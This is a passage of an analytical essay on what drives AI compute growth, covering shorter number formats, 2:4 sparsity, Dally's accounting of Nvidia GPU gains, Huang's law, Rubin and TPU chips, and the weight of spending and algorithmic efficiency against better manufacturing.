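Once most of the energy goes into arithmetic, cheaper arithmetic becomes worthwhile, and the main way to get it is to use fewer bits. Multiplying two binary numbers works like long multiplication on paper. The circuit combines every bit of one number with every bit of the other and adds up the results, so two 8-bit integers need 64 combinations and two 32-bit integers need 1,024. Addition only works along the number once, so its cost rises roughly in line with the width. Dally lists these costs for 45 nm circuits:

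| Operation | Energy (pJ) | Area (µm²) |
|---|---|---|
| Add, 8-bit integer | 0.03 | 36 |
| Add, 32-bit integer | 0.1 | 137 |
| Multiply, 8-bit integer | 0.2 | 282 |
| Multiply, 32-bit integer | 3.1 | 3,495 |
| Multiply, 16-bit floating point | 1.1 | 1,640 |
| Multiply, 32-bit floating point | 3.7 | 7,700 |

Going from 32-bit to 8-bit integers makes a multiplier about twelve times smaller and cuts its energy use by a factor of 15, so a designer can fit more multipliers into the same area and run them on the same power. The saving on moving data is smaller, because that energy falls only in proportion to the number of bits.

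Integers are a poor fit for training because the numbers involved vary enormously in size, especially in the backward pass. A floating-point format handles this range like scientific notation, with a sign, an exponent that sets the scale and a fraction that supplies the digits. The usual 16-bit format uses one bit for the sign, five for the exponent and ten for the fraction. According to Dally, the largest value an 8-bit integer can represent is about 100 times the smallest, while for an 8-bit logarithmic format, a close relative of floating point, the ratio is about 100,000.

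The standard 4-bit floating-point format can represent only 0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2, ±3, ±4 and ±6. To make the format usable, chips attach a scale factor to each small group of numbers. For example, if a group contains 0.012, −0.03 and 0.06, a chip using a scale factor of 0.01 stores them as 1, −3 and 6, and only the 0.012 changes noticeably, to 0.01. If the whole layer shared one scale factor and also contained a 6, all three numbers would round to zero.

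Nvidia's version of the format, NVFP4, stores one 8-bit scale factor for every 16 numbers, so each number takes 4.5 bits in total. Smaller groups would fit the numbers better but need more scale factors. Nvidia's engineers also cut off extreme values. Replacing a few outliers with a lower maximum lets the values that the format can represent sit closer together. This adds error to the outliers but reduces the rounding error on the other numbers by more. Dally said in the lecture that, on typical layers, the best cut-off makes 4 bits almost as accurate as 6.

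Parts of training still need more precision, especially running totals. If a program keeps adding 1 to a total in the 16-bit format, the total stops growing at 2,048, because the next number the format can represent is 2,050 and the sum rounds back down. A long series of small products added to a large total would be lost in the same way. Tensor cores therefore multiply 16-bit numbers but can add up the products in 32 bits. Parameters have a similar problem because each training step changes them only slightly. Near 1, the numbers in the 16-bit format are about 0.001 apart, so steps of 0.0001 would never change a parameter of 1. Developers commonly keep a more precise copy of the parameters for the updates and convert it to the 16-bit format for the matrix products. The extra copy takes up memory but slows training only a little, because nearly all the operations are in the matrix products.

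### Skipping the zeros

Many parameters in a trained network are close to zero, and multiplying by zero is wasted work. Dally and Song Han showed in 2015 that most of the connections in a network can be removed without any loss of accuracy. For years afterwards Dally failed to use this to speed up computation, because the zeros fall in irregular places and tracking them takes more work than skipping them saves.

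Nvidia's solution, on its GPUs since 2020, is to require a pattern in which at least two of every group of four parameters are zero. Suppose a group is 0.9, −0.1, 0.05 and −0.7. The developer sets the middle two to zero, and the chip stores only 0.9 and −0.7 along with their positions. If the inputs are 2, 1, 3 and 1, the chip uses the positions to pick out the first and last, and calculates 0.9 × 2 − 0.7 × 1 = 1.1. The full calculation gives 1.15 and takes twice as many multiplications. After removing parameters throughout the network, the developer trains it a little more so that the remaining ones make up for such errors.

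This 2:4 sparsity doubles the peak speed on the specification sheet. But the developer normally has to train the full network before choosing which parameters to remove, so the method speeds up running models much more than training them.

### Dally's accounting and Huang's law

Dally's 2023 chart runs from the K20X of 2012, at 3.94 trillion operations per second, to the H100, at 4,000 trillion. He explained the thousandfold increase as the product of four factors. In the 2026 lecture, he updated the calculation to include Blackwell, the next chip generation.

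| Source of the gain | To the H100 | To Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 16 | 32 |
| Larger instructions | 12.5 | about 13 |
| Better manufacturing | 2.5 | 3 |
| Sparsity | 2 | 2 |
| Two dies in one GPU | | 2 |
| Total | 1,000 | 5,000 |

Dally did not state the updated factor for instructions; the figure of 13 is inferred from the total. Measured by the number of doublings each source contributes, manufacturing accounts for about 13% of the gain in both versions. Number formats account for 40% of the earlier gain, instructions 37% and sparsity 10%. Dally drew the same conclusion about the future. "Increasingly, more of the gains are coming from architecture rather than process technology," he said, according to the NUS School of Computing's *NUS hosts NVIDIA Chief Scientist William Dally for Distinguished Speakers Series* (2026).

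The trend is called Huang's law, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. *Heeding Huang's Law*, a post by Merritt on Nvidia's own blog, says that IEEE Spectrum coined the term and a Wall Street Journal column made it popular. A thousandfold gain in ten years means a doubling every year, twice as fast as Moore's law. But each step in Huang's law requires a new invention, whereas Moore's law relied on a single repeatable method for much of its history.

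Del Sozzo and colleagues object that Huang's law mixes speeds at different precisions, which they estimate makes the rate of progress look nearly twice as high as it is. For 16-bit operations without sparsity, they find that the speed of Nvidia's best data-centre chips doubles every 1.43 years. That is about a 130-fold gain in ten years, compared with 32-fold if speed doubled every two years. The 130-fold gain includes the contribution of tensor cores, so the objection weakens the case for formats and sparsity but not the case for matrix units.

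The H100's specifications also support this case. The chip reaches 4,000 trillion operations per second only with 8-bit numbers and half the parameters set to zero. A developer who trains in 16 bits and uses every parameter gets about 990 trillion, which is 250 times the K20X's speed instead of 1,000. How much of the remaining fourfold gain counts as progress depends on whether training works as well with 8-bit numbers.

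The four factors also depend on one another more than the multiplication suggests. With only simple instructions, arithmetic takes 1.5 of every 31.5 picojoules, so even eliminating the energy used for arithmetic would save less than 5% of the total. Shorter formats became valuable because matrix instructions had already removed most of the overhead. If the formats had been introduced first, the measured gain from them would have been almost zero, and the gain from the instructions much larger. Dally also measures manufacturing by the improvement in performance per watt, so it gets no separate credit for the extra transistors that designers used to build the matrix units. Dally told his audience that Nvidia had "kind of cheated a little bit" with the factor of two for a second die, which comes from giving the customer twice as much silicon rather than from better design or better transistors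 in the usual sense.

### The chips of 2026

Nvidia's current chip, Rubin, shows how much speed now depends on the type of calculation. NVIDIA gives these peaks for a single Rubin GPU:

| Type of calculation | Operations per second |
|---|---|
| 32-bit, ordinary cores | 1.3 × 10^14 |
| 16-bit, matrix units | 4 × 10^15 |
| 8-bit, matrix units | 1.75 × 10^16 |
| 4-bit, matrix units, training | 3.5 × 10^16 |
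| 4-bit, matrix units, inference with sparsity | 5 × 10^16 |

The same chip is about 270 times as fast at 4-bit matrix training as at ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Both speeds come from one process node, so the gap is strong, direct evidence of what specialised design can do, though it would be smaller on a chip that devoted more of its area to 32-bit arithmetic.

Rubin is a much smaller advance for a developer who needs 16 bits. At that precision it is about four times as fast as the H100 of 2022, but it has two dies instead of one, so each die is only about twice as fast. Rubin runs almost nine times as fast at 4 bits as at 16. That is more than double the gain Epoch AI's rule of thumb predicts, presumably because NVIDIA gave most of the new circuitry to the short formats. NVIDIA's figures show the same pattern in the step from Blackwell to Rubin. Training speed at 4 bits rose from 1 × 10^16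 to 3.5 × 10^16 operations per second, while the increase from 208 billion to 336 billion transistors would alone account for a factor of only 1.6.

Google has also moved to 4 bits. Its widely available chip, Ironwood, reaches about 4.6 × 10^15 operations per second at 8 bits. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) describes two successors, the TPU 8t for training and the TPU 8i for running models, with 4-bit peaks of 1.26 × 10^16 and 1.01 × 10^16 operations per second. Support for 4-bit numbers doubles the speed of the matrix unit, which explains most of the 8t's 2.7-fold lead over Ironwood. TSMC makes both on its 3 nm family of processes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google splits its TPU into two chips for the first time*. In November 2026, Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* still listed both as "coming soon".

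Google is now specialising the parts around the matrix unit too. The 8t has a separate processor for looking up scattered entries in large tables, a task that a grid of multipliers does badly. Google also enlarged the chip's circuits for the small steps between matrix products, so that those steps can run while the matrix unit is busy. The 8i has a unit that only combines results from different cores.

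### How narrow a chip should be

Specialising a circuit is risky because the work it was designed for may change. Dally gives the example of DeepSeek V3, a Chinese language model whose developers redesigned the attention step. A chip with the older form of attention fixed in its circuits would have run the new model badly. He would rather build matrix multiplication into the chip, since nearly every network needs it, and leave the rest to software.

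Lu (2026) turned this preference into a formula in *Modernizing Amdahl's Law*. Lu divides a chip's work into a share S, where more computation keeps improving the results, and a remainder, where it doesn't. He assumes that the share S must run on programmable circuits, because researchers keep changing its methods, and that specialised circuits do the remainder R times as efficiently. Giving a small fraction x of the chip to specialised circuits then saves (1 − S) × (R − 1) × x of the running time and adds S × x. The change shortens the total running time only if R is greater than 1 ÷ (1 − S). If S is 90%, specialised circuits have to be more than ten times as efficient as programmable ones, and if S is 95%, more than twenty times.

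Lu classes matrix units as programmable and describes the TPU as a chip for dense matrix arithmetic in general, not for any particular model. On that definition, his formula is an argument against building one version of attention into silicon, but not against matrix units, which are the source of most of the measured gains. It would count against them only if researchers moved to networks that don't consist mainly of matrix products.

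Hooker's hardware lottery gives researchers a strong reason not to make that move. It also means that some of the gain from specialised design comes from researchers fitting their models to the hardware. When an audience member at the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* lecture asked Dally whether there was a way to break that cycle, he replied, "Why would we want to?"

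## The case that spending and algorithms matter more than better chips

No chip has improved as fast as the largest training runs have grown. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) estimated the number of operations used to train well-known AI systems, from AlexNet in 2012 to AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself to play Go, in 2017. The compute used in the largest runs doubled every 3.4 months and rose more than 300,000-fold. At the pace of Moore's law, a doubling every two years, it would have risen sevenfold. Most of the growth therefore had to come from using more chips and running them for longer, which takes money. Over the same years, researchers also reduced the number of operations needed to reach a given result, an improvement that didn't come directly from better chips.

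### More money for more chips

OpenAI counted operations when a paper gave enough detail. Otherwise, it estimated compute from the hardware used, usually assuming 33% utilisation. The two methods' results for AlexNet differed by less than 10%. OpenAI aimed for accuracy within a factor of two or three, an error that hardly matters for a 300,000-fold increase.

Moore's law understates how much AI chips improved, because specialised design made them improve faster. The V100's matrix units were about 80 times as fast as AlexNet's GTX 580, which had a peak of 1.58 × 10^12 operations per second. That still leaves a factor of nearly 4,000 to explain. OpenAI partly credited custom hardware, but thought the main causes were that researchers kept finding ways to use more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them.

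Some of what looks like the effect of spending in these figures came from better algorithms and networking. Between 2014 and 2016, large training runs used 10 to 100 GPUs, and OpenAI noted that larger runs had limited value because splitting the training examples among more chips brought diminishing returns. Spending on larger clusters became worthwhile once researchers had learned to train on huge batches of examples and the links between chips had become faster.

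The 3.4-month doubling also did not last. A later forum post, *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, found less than one further doubling between 2018 and 2021. Epoch AI's longer series shows growth of four to five times a year, while a 3.4-month doubling would mean growth of more than eleven times a year.

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) directly measured the cost of training 41 models released between late 2015 and the end of 2023, each among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. It counted only the value that the hardware lost during each run. It assumed that a chip loses value as newer ones improve and is worth 72% of its price after a year, so a 100-day run uses up about 9% of the hardware's value. For the chips in the earlier worked example, that is $53 million instead of $41 million.

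With servers, networking and electricity included, the cost of these runs grew by a factor of 2.4 a year from 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. When Cottier and colleagues used cloud rental prices instead, costs were about twice as high but grew at almost the same rate. Spending growth of 2.4 times a year accounts for somewhat more than half of the doublings in training compute.

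GPT-4 cost $40 million to train by this method, but its hardware would have cost about $800 million to buy. In 2018, OpenAI believed the largest training runs used hardware worth less than $10 million.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified in May 2026 that the company expected to spend $50 billion on compute that year, up from about $30 million in 2017, according to a wire story on the Chinese portal Sina (新浪网), *OpenAI总裁：今年预计在算力上花费500亿美元* (2026). That is an average increase of 2.3 times a year, close to the rate for training runs. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) shows faster recent growth, with the 2026 figure at three times that of 2025. Anthropic's compute cost $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026).

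Companies have committed to spend even more. Anthropic had $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations by November, mostly for computing and some running to 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of that, $70.7 billion is due within a year. OpenAI told investors in February that it planned to spend about $600 billion on compute. Reports of its plans in July differ. *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B* (Hess, 2026) gives $750 billion by 2030, while *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026) gives $856 billion.

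These totals cover experiments and running models for customers as well as training, and most of the committed money has yet to be spent. But they show how much developers will spend to get more computing power than cheaper chips alone would give them. Investors supply much of the cash. OpenAI announced $110 billion of new investment in February, $30 billion of it from Nvidia, in *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026). It expects to burn $45 billion this year, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026).

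### Fewer operations for the same result

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, measured how much compute newer networks needed to match AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet, where its five guesses included the right label for 79.1% of photographs. They trained each network, mostly from public code, and counted compute only until it reached that accuracy. They calculated compute by multiplying the number of operations per image by the number of images in the dataset and the number of passes through it.

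| Network | Saving from fewer passes | Saving per pass | Total saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet (2014) | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet v1 (2017) | 8.2 | 1.35 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet v2 (2018) | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 (2019) | 22 | 2.0 | 44 |

GoogLeNet needed over twice as many operations per pass as AlexNet, but so few passes that its training took fewer operations overall. By 2019 the total saving was 44-fold, which means efficiency doubled every 16 months. Moore's law would have given an 11-fold gain over the same seven years. Hernandez and Brown counted operations rather than hours or dollars, so the 44-fold figure doesn't include any gains from faster chips. They found a larger gain in translation, where the transformer matched a 2014 system three years later with 61 times less training compute.

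The figure of 44 depends on some debatable choices. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and stopping there would have reduced the gain to 30. Hernandez and Brown also shrank the training steps more smoothly for every network except AlexNet, which often raised the measured efficiency by a factor of two to four. They still think 44 is probably too low, because their method gives no credit for reaching a level of performance the first time. It counts AlexNet as zero progress, although earlier methods might have needed vastly more compute to match it.

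Language models are harder to compare this way, since few researchers retrain old ones. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used statistics instead. They collected published results for 231 models on three standard collections of text, together with each model's size, amount of training data and date. The results measure how well a model predicts the next token, and the prediction error is called the loss. They then fitted a formula of this kind:

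loss = A ÷ (effective parameters)^α + B ÷ (effective training tokens)^β

The formula calculates effective parameters and effective data by increasing the real numbers by a constant percentage each year. If a 2022 model predicts text better than a 2018 model of the same size trained on the same amount of data, the formula attributes the difference to better methods. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so the two gains multiply. For example, if effective parameters doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12 months, effective compute would double every 8 months.

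In the version of the formula that Ho and colleagues preferred, algorithmic efficiency doubled every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. They extended the trend from 2014 to 2023 and estimated a gain of about 22,000-fold, using a slightly faster rate from ten versions of the formula. The total is extremely sensitive to the rate. Nine years of doubling every 8.4 months gives about 7,400-fold, while the two ends of the interval give 190-fold and 17 million-fold. Ho and colleagues call the extrapolation naive and point out that no pair of models in their data shows a gain of even 10,000-fold. Newer models also tend to be larger, so the effects of date and size are hard to separate, and the estimate counts better training data as algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) later revised the total to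 about 3,360-fold.

With the original figures, the case against chips looks very strong. Ho and colleagues estimate that actual training compute grew about a millionfold between 2014 and 2023, and that better algorithms brought the growth in effective compute to 22 billion-fold. Chips that followed Moore's law would have improved 23-fold in those nine years, which accounts for about an eighth of the doublings in effective compute. Matrix units and shorter number formats would raise that share, but spending and algorithms would still account for most of the growth. However, Ho and colleagues credit compute with 60–95% of the performance gains and algorithms with only 5–40%, so the argument depends mainly on whether the extra compute came from bigger budgets or better chips.

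### How much of this depends on chips

People who credit hardware can reply that budgets grew because each dollar bought more computation. Training Grok 4, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, in 100 days at 33% utilisation would take about 110 million of AlexNet's graphics cards, or about 180,000 H100s. Several companies can pay for that many H100s, but no investor would have paid for 110 million of the older cards. On this view, spending grew because of better chips, so a calculation that credits spending separately understates the contribution of chips.

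That is a good argument that cheap operations were necessary, but a weaker one that they caused the spending. OpenAI extended its series back to 1959 and found that training compute doubled about every two years until 2012. That is about the pace of Moore's law, which suggests that budgets per run barely rose even as operations became cheaper. However, the older estimates are rough, and hardware may have had to pass a threshold before neural networks were worth paying for.

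Falling chip prices also do not easily explain how fast spending has grown. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year, which makes each operation 23% cheaper. To explain a 2.4-fold annual rise in spending, that 23% price cut would have to make developers triple the number of operations they buy every year. In 2026, hourly GPU rental prices rose by about 30%, according to Epoch AI's May article, while OpenAI planned to triple its compute spending that year.

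Revenue is a more likely cause of the recent growth. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic's S-1, more on "Mo' Money & Mo' Problems"*, calculates from Anthropic's prospectus that the company spent $2.51 on compute for each dollar of revenue in early 2025 and 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. Its compute costs quadrupled in the year to that quarter because customers were paying far more for what the chips produced. The models they paid for were built with earlier, cheaper compute, so this doesn't rule out hardware as a cause.

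The hardware side has a better reply on algorithms, because Hooker's hardware lottery applies to some of the most successful ones. The designers of GoogLeNet, which supplies the first 4.3-fold saving in the table, wanted a network that "exploits our current hardware by utilizing computations on dense matrices", as Hernandez and Brown quote them. The transformer is an even clearer case, because in training it can process all the tokens of a text together, in large matrix products. The LSTM, the leading design for language before it, reads a text one token at a time, and each step has to wait for the one before. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of about seven, and add that this may understate its importance if it also gave developers a convenient way to use more compute.

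Some algorithmic gains also appear only with a lot of compute, so a researcher with 2012 hardware would have seen little reason to switch from LSTMs to transformers. Gundlach and colleagues trained small versions of both and found that the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one.

Finding efficient methods can take a lot of compute too. The last step in the table, from ShuffleNet to EfficientNet, came largely from a program that searched through possible network designs, and the 44-fold figure doesn't include the compute used in that search. By OpenAI's estimates, an earlier search of this kind used several thousand times as much compute as training AlexNet.

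### Evidence that could separate the two readings

The most useful evidence on whether cheaper computing drives spending would be a change in chip prices that demand didn't cause, such as one caused by a failed process node or a sudden glut of factory capacity. If cheaper computing does drive spending, budgets should stall when computing stops getting cheaper, even at companies whose revenue is still rising. The price rise of 2026 is a poor test because the developers' own demand probably caused it. The Information has since reported unsold servers and falling rental rates. If developers cut their orders while computing gets cheaper, that would count against the hardware explanation.

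To test how much algorithms matter, researchers could run new methods on old machines and old methods on new ones. Ho and colleagues describe such an experiment with SAT solvers, programs that look for a way to satisfy a long list of logical conditions. It ran 2019 solvers on 1999 computers and solvers from the early 2000s on 2019 computers. The two combinations solved a similar number of problems, so software and hardware had contributed about equally. An equivalent test for language models would use a modern training method with the chips and budget of 2012, and train an LSTM on a modern cluster. Gundlach and colleagues have done part of this, but their largest model had 29 million parameters, and their figures for large runs are extrapolations.

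Such a test should record both running time and the number of operations. An operation count alone misses the advantage of a method that keeps a GPU's matrix units busy, and running time alone doesn't show how much arithmetic a method saves. If the transformer's lead over the LSTM were much larger in hours on a GPU than in FLOP, the difference would measure how much of that lead comes from the transformer's fit with the chip.

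## Smaller transistors or better design: dividing the credit

Dally's figure of a 2.5-fold gain from manufacturing covers the decade between Nvidia's K20X chip of 2012 and its H100 of 2022. The published specifications of both chips allow a rough check of this figure.

| | K20X | H100 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | 28 nm | TSMC 4N (5 nm family) | |
| Transistors | 7.08 billion | 80 billion | 11.3 |
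| Die area | 561 mm² | 814 mm² | 1.45 |
| Transistors per mm² | 12.6 million | 98.3 million | 7.8 |
| Clock speed | 732 MHz | about 1,850 MHz | 2.5 |
| Power | 235 W | 700 W | 3.0 |
| 32-bit operations per second, ordinary cores | 3.95 × 10^12 | 6 × 10^13 | 15 |

The K20X's clock speed and power come from *Tesla K20X GPU Accelerator*, published by Nvidia, and its arithmetic speed from a later Nvidia data sheet. Transistor counts, die areas and the H100's power are from TechPowerUp, an online chip database. The H100's clock speed is from Wccftech's *NVIDIA Hopper H100 With 4th Gen Tensor Core Is Twice As Fast*, and its 32-bit speed is Nvidia's pre-launch figure, as reported by Club386 (2022). The H100 can't always sustain its top clock speed, so the true ratio may be a little below 2.5.

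With 11.3 times as many transistors, each switching 2.5 times as often, the H100 can do about 29 times as much switching as the K20X. If manufacturing gets all the credit for that increase, it contributes more than eleven times as much as Dally estimates and accounts for 48% of the doublings in the thousandfold gain, rather than 13%. Leaving out the larger die reduces the 29-fold increase to 20-fold and the share to 43%. These figures are only illustrative, since many transistors sit in memory circuits that rarely switch, and clock speed depends on design as well as on the manufacturing process.

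### Why the answers differ so much

Both figures describe the same shrink. In the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* lecture, Dally said that the node names suggest a gain of about seven (28 divided by 4), but that the spacing of the metal wires, which he thinks is what matters, shrank by slightly less than a factor of three. Shrinking by a factor of 2.8 in each direction fits about 7.8 times as many transistors (2.8 × 2.8) in the same area, which matches the density increase in the table. The energy per operation fell by much less because Dennard scaling had ended.

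Dally counts only the energy saving as manufacturing. This makes sense if power limits a chip, because extra transistors are of little use to a designer who doesn't have the power to run them. Manufacturing's factor is close to 2.5 if the gain from the extra transistors is credited to design, and 20 or more if it is credited to manufacturing.

The energy accounting also has a problem. Dally's factor for number formats is an energy saving too, since he counts a fourfold gain each time the number of bits halves. If all his factors were energy savings, the energy per operation would have fallen a thousandfold, and a chip that draws three times the power would be 3,000 times as fast, but the H100 is only 1,000 times as fast. Either some of the factors are too large, or the savings in arithmetic don't extend to the rest of the chip.

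### Gains with and without a new node

Nvidia sometimes released a new design without moving to a new node, which gives a second check. The speeds here come from Dally's 2023 chart, and the node assignments come from his 2026 lecture.

| Step | Node | Gain in speed | Main change in format or instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| K20X to M40 | 28 nm, unchanged | 1.7 | |
| M40 to P100 | 28 to 16 nm | 3.1 | 16-bit numbers |
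| P100 to V100 | 16 nm, unchanged | 5.9 | Tensor cores |
| V100 to Q8000 | 16 nm, unchanged | 2.1 | 8-bit numbers |
| Q8000 to A100 | 16 to 7 nm | 4.8 | Sparsity |
| A100 to H100 | 7 to 5 nm | 3.2 | |

The three steps that stayed on the same node multiply to a 21-fold gain, and the three that moved to a new node multiply to 47-fold. Smaller transistors can't explain the 21-fold gain, although the V100's die is also a third larger than the P100's. The 47-fold gain includes a doubling from 16-bit numbers and another from sparsity. Without those doublings, it is about 12-fold, which is a more plausible upper estimate of manufacturing's contribution than 29-fold.

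Even that 12 includes some gains from design. The A100 and H100 figures are both for 8-bit numbers with sparsity, so the format doesn't change between them. According to Wccftech, the H100 has 132 processor blocks instead of the A100's 108 and runs at a 31% higher clock speed. Together, those changes increase performance by a factor of 1.6, and the rest of the increase comes from matrix units that do twice as much per cycle. Doubling their output was a design decision, but Nvidia also had 80 billion transistors to work with instead of 54 billion.

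A longer series also suggests that 2.5 is low as a measure of speed. In *KHARMA*, a chapter on software for simulating black holes, Prather (2024) fitted a trend to the double-precision (64-bit) speed of GPUs from 2006 to 2023, excluding matrix units. Speed grew about 30-fold per decade, which Prather attributes to rising transistor counts. However, chip companies choose how much of a die to devote to 64-bit arithmetic, so the trend partly reflects design too.

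### Fuchs and Wentzlaff's model

Fuchs and Wentzlaff, in *The Accelerator Wall* (2019), divided the credit more systematically. They compared the improvement of real chips at a task with the improvement that their transistors alone would predict:

gain = transistor-driven gain × specialisation return

They measured the gain on the task itself, for instance in video frames per second. To estimate how much of it came from transistors, they built a model from the data sheets of 1,612 CPUs and 1,001 GPUs. The model's inputs are a chip's process node, die area or transistor count, clock speed and power limit. Where a company hadn't published the transistor count, they estimated it from the die area divided by the square of the node size. Doubling that ratio gives only about 1.84 times as many transistors, because designers find it harder to use all the space on a large chip.

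The model then calculates how many of the transistors the chip can run within its power limit. For example, an 800 mm² chip at 5 nm could in principle do about 1,000 times as much as a 25 mm² chip at 45 nm, but an 800-watt limit reduces that to about 300 times.

Bitcoin-mining chips show how to divide the credit. They compute one fixed function repeatedly, and between 2012 and 2016 the number of results per second per square millimetre rose 510-fold. Better transistors account for a factor of 307, and dividing 510 by 307 gives a specialisation return of 1.7.

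| Chips and task | Gain | Specialisation return |
|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin mining chips, speed per mm² | 510 | 1.7 |
| Video decoding chips, speed | 64 | Below 1 for the fastest |
| GPUs from 65 to 16 nm, frame rates in games | 13–16 | 1.0–1.6 |
| FPGAs running AlexNet, speed | 24 | Up to 6 |
| FPGAs running VGG-16, speed | 9 | Up to 6 |

FPGAs are chips whose circuits a user can rearrange after manufacture, and VGG-16 is a larger image network from 2014. A return below 1 means a chip improved less than its transistors did. Neural networks had by far the highest returns, but even there the fastest chips led because they used more of the available circuits. For GPUs, the first design on a new node usually had a lower return than the last design on the old one, and later designs on the same node then caught up.

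This method credits manufacturing with every added transistor that the chip has enough power to run, so it assumes an answer to the disputed question. It also counts gains from better software and algorithms as part of the specialisation return. Dividing the thousandfold gain from the K20X to the H100 by the crude factor of 29, used here in place of the full model, gives a return of about 35, far above anything in the table. For ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the same division gives about 0.5. Nvidia increased the number of ordinary cores only 6.3-fold and used much of the remaining space for matrix units and 33 times as much on-chip cache.

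Fuchs and Wentzlaff found that most of the gain from specialisation came when designers first moved a task to a new kind of chip. Mining chips are about 600,000 times as fast per square millimetre as the first CPU used for mining, but once miners had moved to dedicated chips, nearly all further progress came from newer nodes. There are only so many ways to arrange a given calculation on a fixed number of transistors. They therefore expected gains from specialisation to run out soon after the number of transistors on a chip stops growing, a limit they called the accelerator wall. Assuming that 5 nm would be the last node, they projected that neural networks on FPGAs would become only 2.1 to 3.4 times faster.

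An article for SIGARCH, a professional group for computer architects, described a paradox. An important application attracts designers, who soon find nearly the best possible chip for it and leave little to improve. Deep learning had not reached that point in 2019. Dally (2019) took the opposite view in *The Future of Computing*, telling a conference that Moore's law was dead but that accelerators could keep improving.

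### What has happened since 2019

Factories went past 5 nm and transistor budgets kept growing, so the wall itself remains untested. But dividing each chip's speed by its number of transistors can test the claim that design gains come in one-off jumps. These speeds are for matrix units without sparsity, except for the P100, which has no matrix units. The A100's speeds come from Dally's slides for the ACM, a computing society.

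| Chip | Transistors (billions) | 16-bit speed per billion transistors | 8-bit speed per billion transistors |
|---|---|---|---|
| P100 (2016) | 15.3 | 1.4 | |
| V100 (2017) | 21.1 | 5.9 | |
| A100 (2020) | 54.2 | 5.8 | 12 |
| H100 (2022) | 80 | 12 | 25 |
| Rubin (2026) | 336 | 12 | 52 |

(Speeds are in trillions of operations per second.)

At 16 bits, the pattern fits the prediction well. Tensor cores raised speed per transistor more than fourfold, and the next generation did not raise it further. The H100 then doubled it, partly through a faster clock, and Rubin is no better than the H100 on this measure. So having 4.2 times as many transistors accounts for the whole fourfold increase in 16-bit speed since 2022.

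The 8-bit column supports Dally's view instead. Speed per transistor has doubled with each chip in that column, and Rubin is faster still at 4 bits. Nvidia has kept improving its designs by moving its circuits to shorter number formats, but designers can gain from each halving of the bits only once. Fuchs and Wentzlaff were right about a fixed calculation, but they gave less weight to the possibility that AI developers would change the calculation to suit the chip.

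*Area Bloating and the Future of Specialization* (Yu and Wentzlaff, 2026), a newer paper from the same Princeton group, suggests that specialisation itself needs plentiful transistors. Over the past decade, the number of transistors grew while voltage hardly fell, so chips had more transistors than they could run at once. Designers lost little by giving some of them a narrow job and leaving them idle the rest of the time. Now that transistors are shrinking more slowly, idle circuits take up space that designers need.

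Yu and Wentzlaff modelled the next eight nodes, from 3 nm to one called A1.8. To keep performance growing at its past rate, chips would need at least 78.4 times the area and would cost at least 117.4 times as much to make. A die the size of the H100's would grow to about 64,000 mm², or nine-tenths of a 300 mm wafer. No company is likely to build such a chip, so either performance will grow more slowly or designers will have to change their approach. Stacking layers of circuits would provide more area, and the model suggests that liquid cooling could keep a limited number of layers running. Yu and Wentzlaff also recommend less specialisation, with circuits that can switch between several tasks. This advice matters most for chips that combine many separate accelerators, which waste much more space than a matrix unit that is busy most of the time.

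### Larger dies and more power

Some of the gain comes from larger dies and higher power use rather than smaller transistors or better design. *Summarizing CPU and GPU Design Trends with Product Data* (Sun, Agostini and colleagues, 2019) covers 4,031 processors released since 2000. Sun and colleagues found that GPUs kept pace with Moore's law because transistors shrank and the largest dies grew. The power of top GPUs rose from about 150 to 300 watts. Clock speeds tripled, from around 600 MHz to 1.8 GHz, which Sun and colleagues consider the most important cause of faster GPUs.

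Between the K20X and the H100, the die grew by a factor of 1.45 and power by a factor of 3. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, speed rose 15-fold but speed per watt only fivefold. Sun and colleagues found that GPU speed per watt doubled every three to four years, which would multiply it by 6 to 10 in a decade. The fivefold gain of the H100's ordinary cores is slightly below that range.

Single dies are already almost as large as they can be. Readly (2024) puts the printing equipment's limit at about 858 mm², with anything above 800 mm² effectively at that limit. Blackwell's process also could not fit many more transistors into a given area than the H100's. Blackwell has 2.6 times as many transistors as the H100. The second die accounts for a factor of 2, and more transistors on each die account for the remaining factor of 1.3.

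A buyer has to pay for the second die and the electricity, so these gains are worth less than they look in a comparison of chip speeds. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that GPU improvements have generally come with higher prices and energy use, unlike CPU improvements in the late twentieth century. The very fast links that two dies need are an achievement of both packaging and circuit design. But a company could get much of the same speed by buying two chips, so most of the credit for this factor goes to spending.

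### What each is worth without the other

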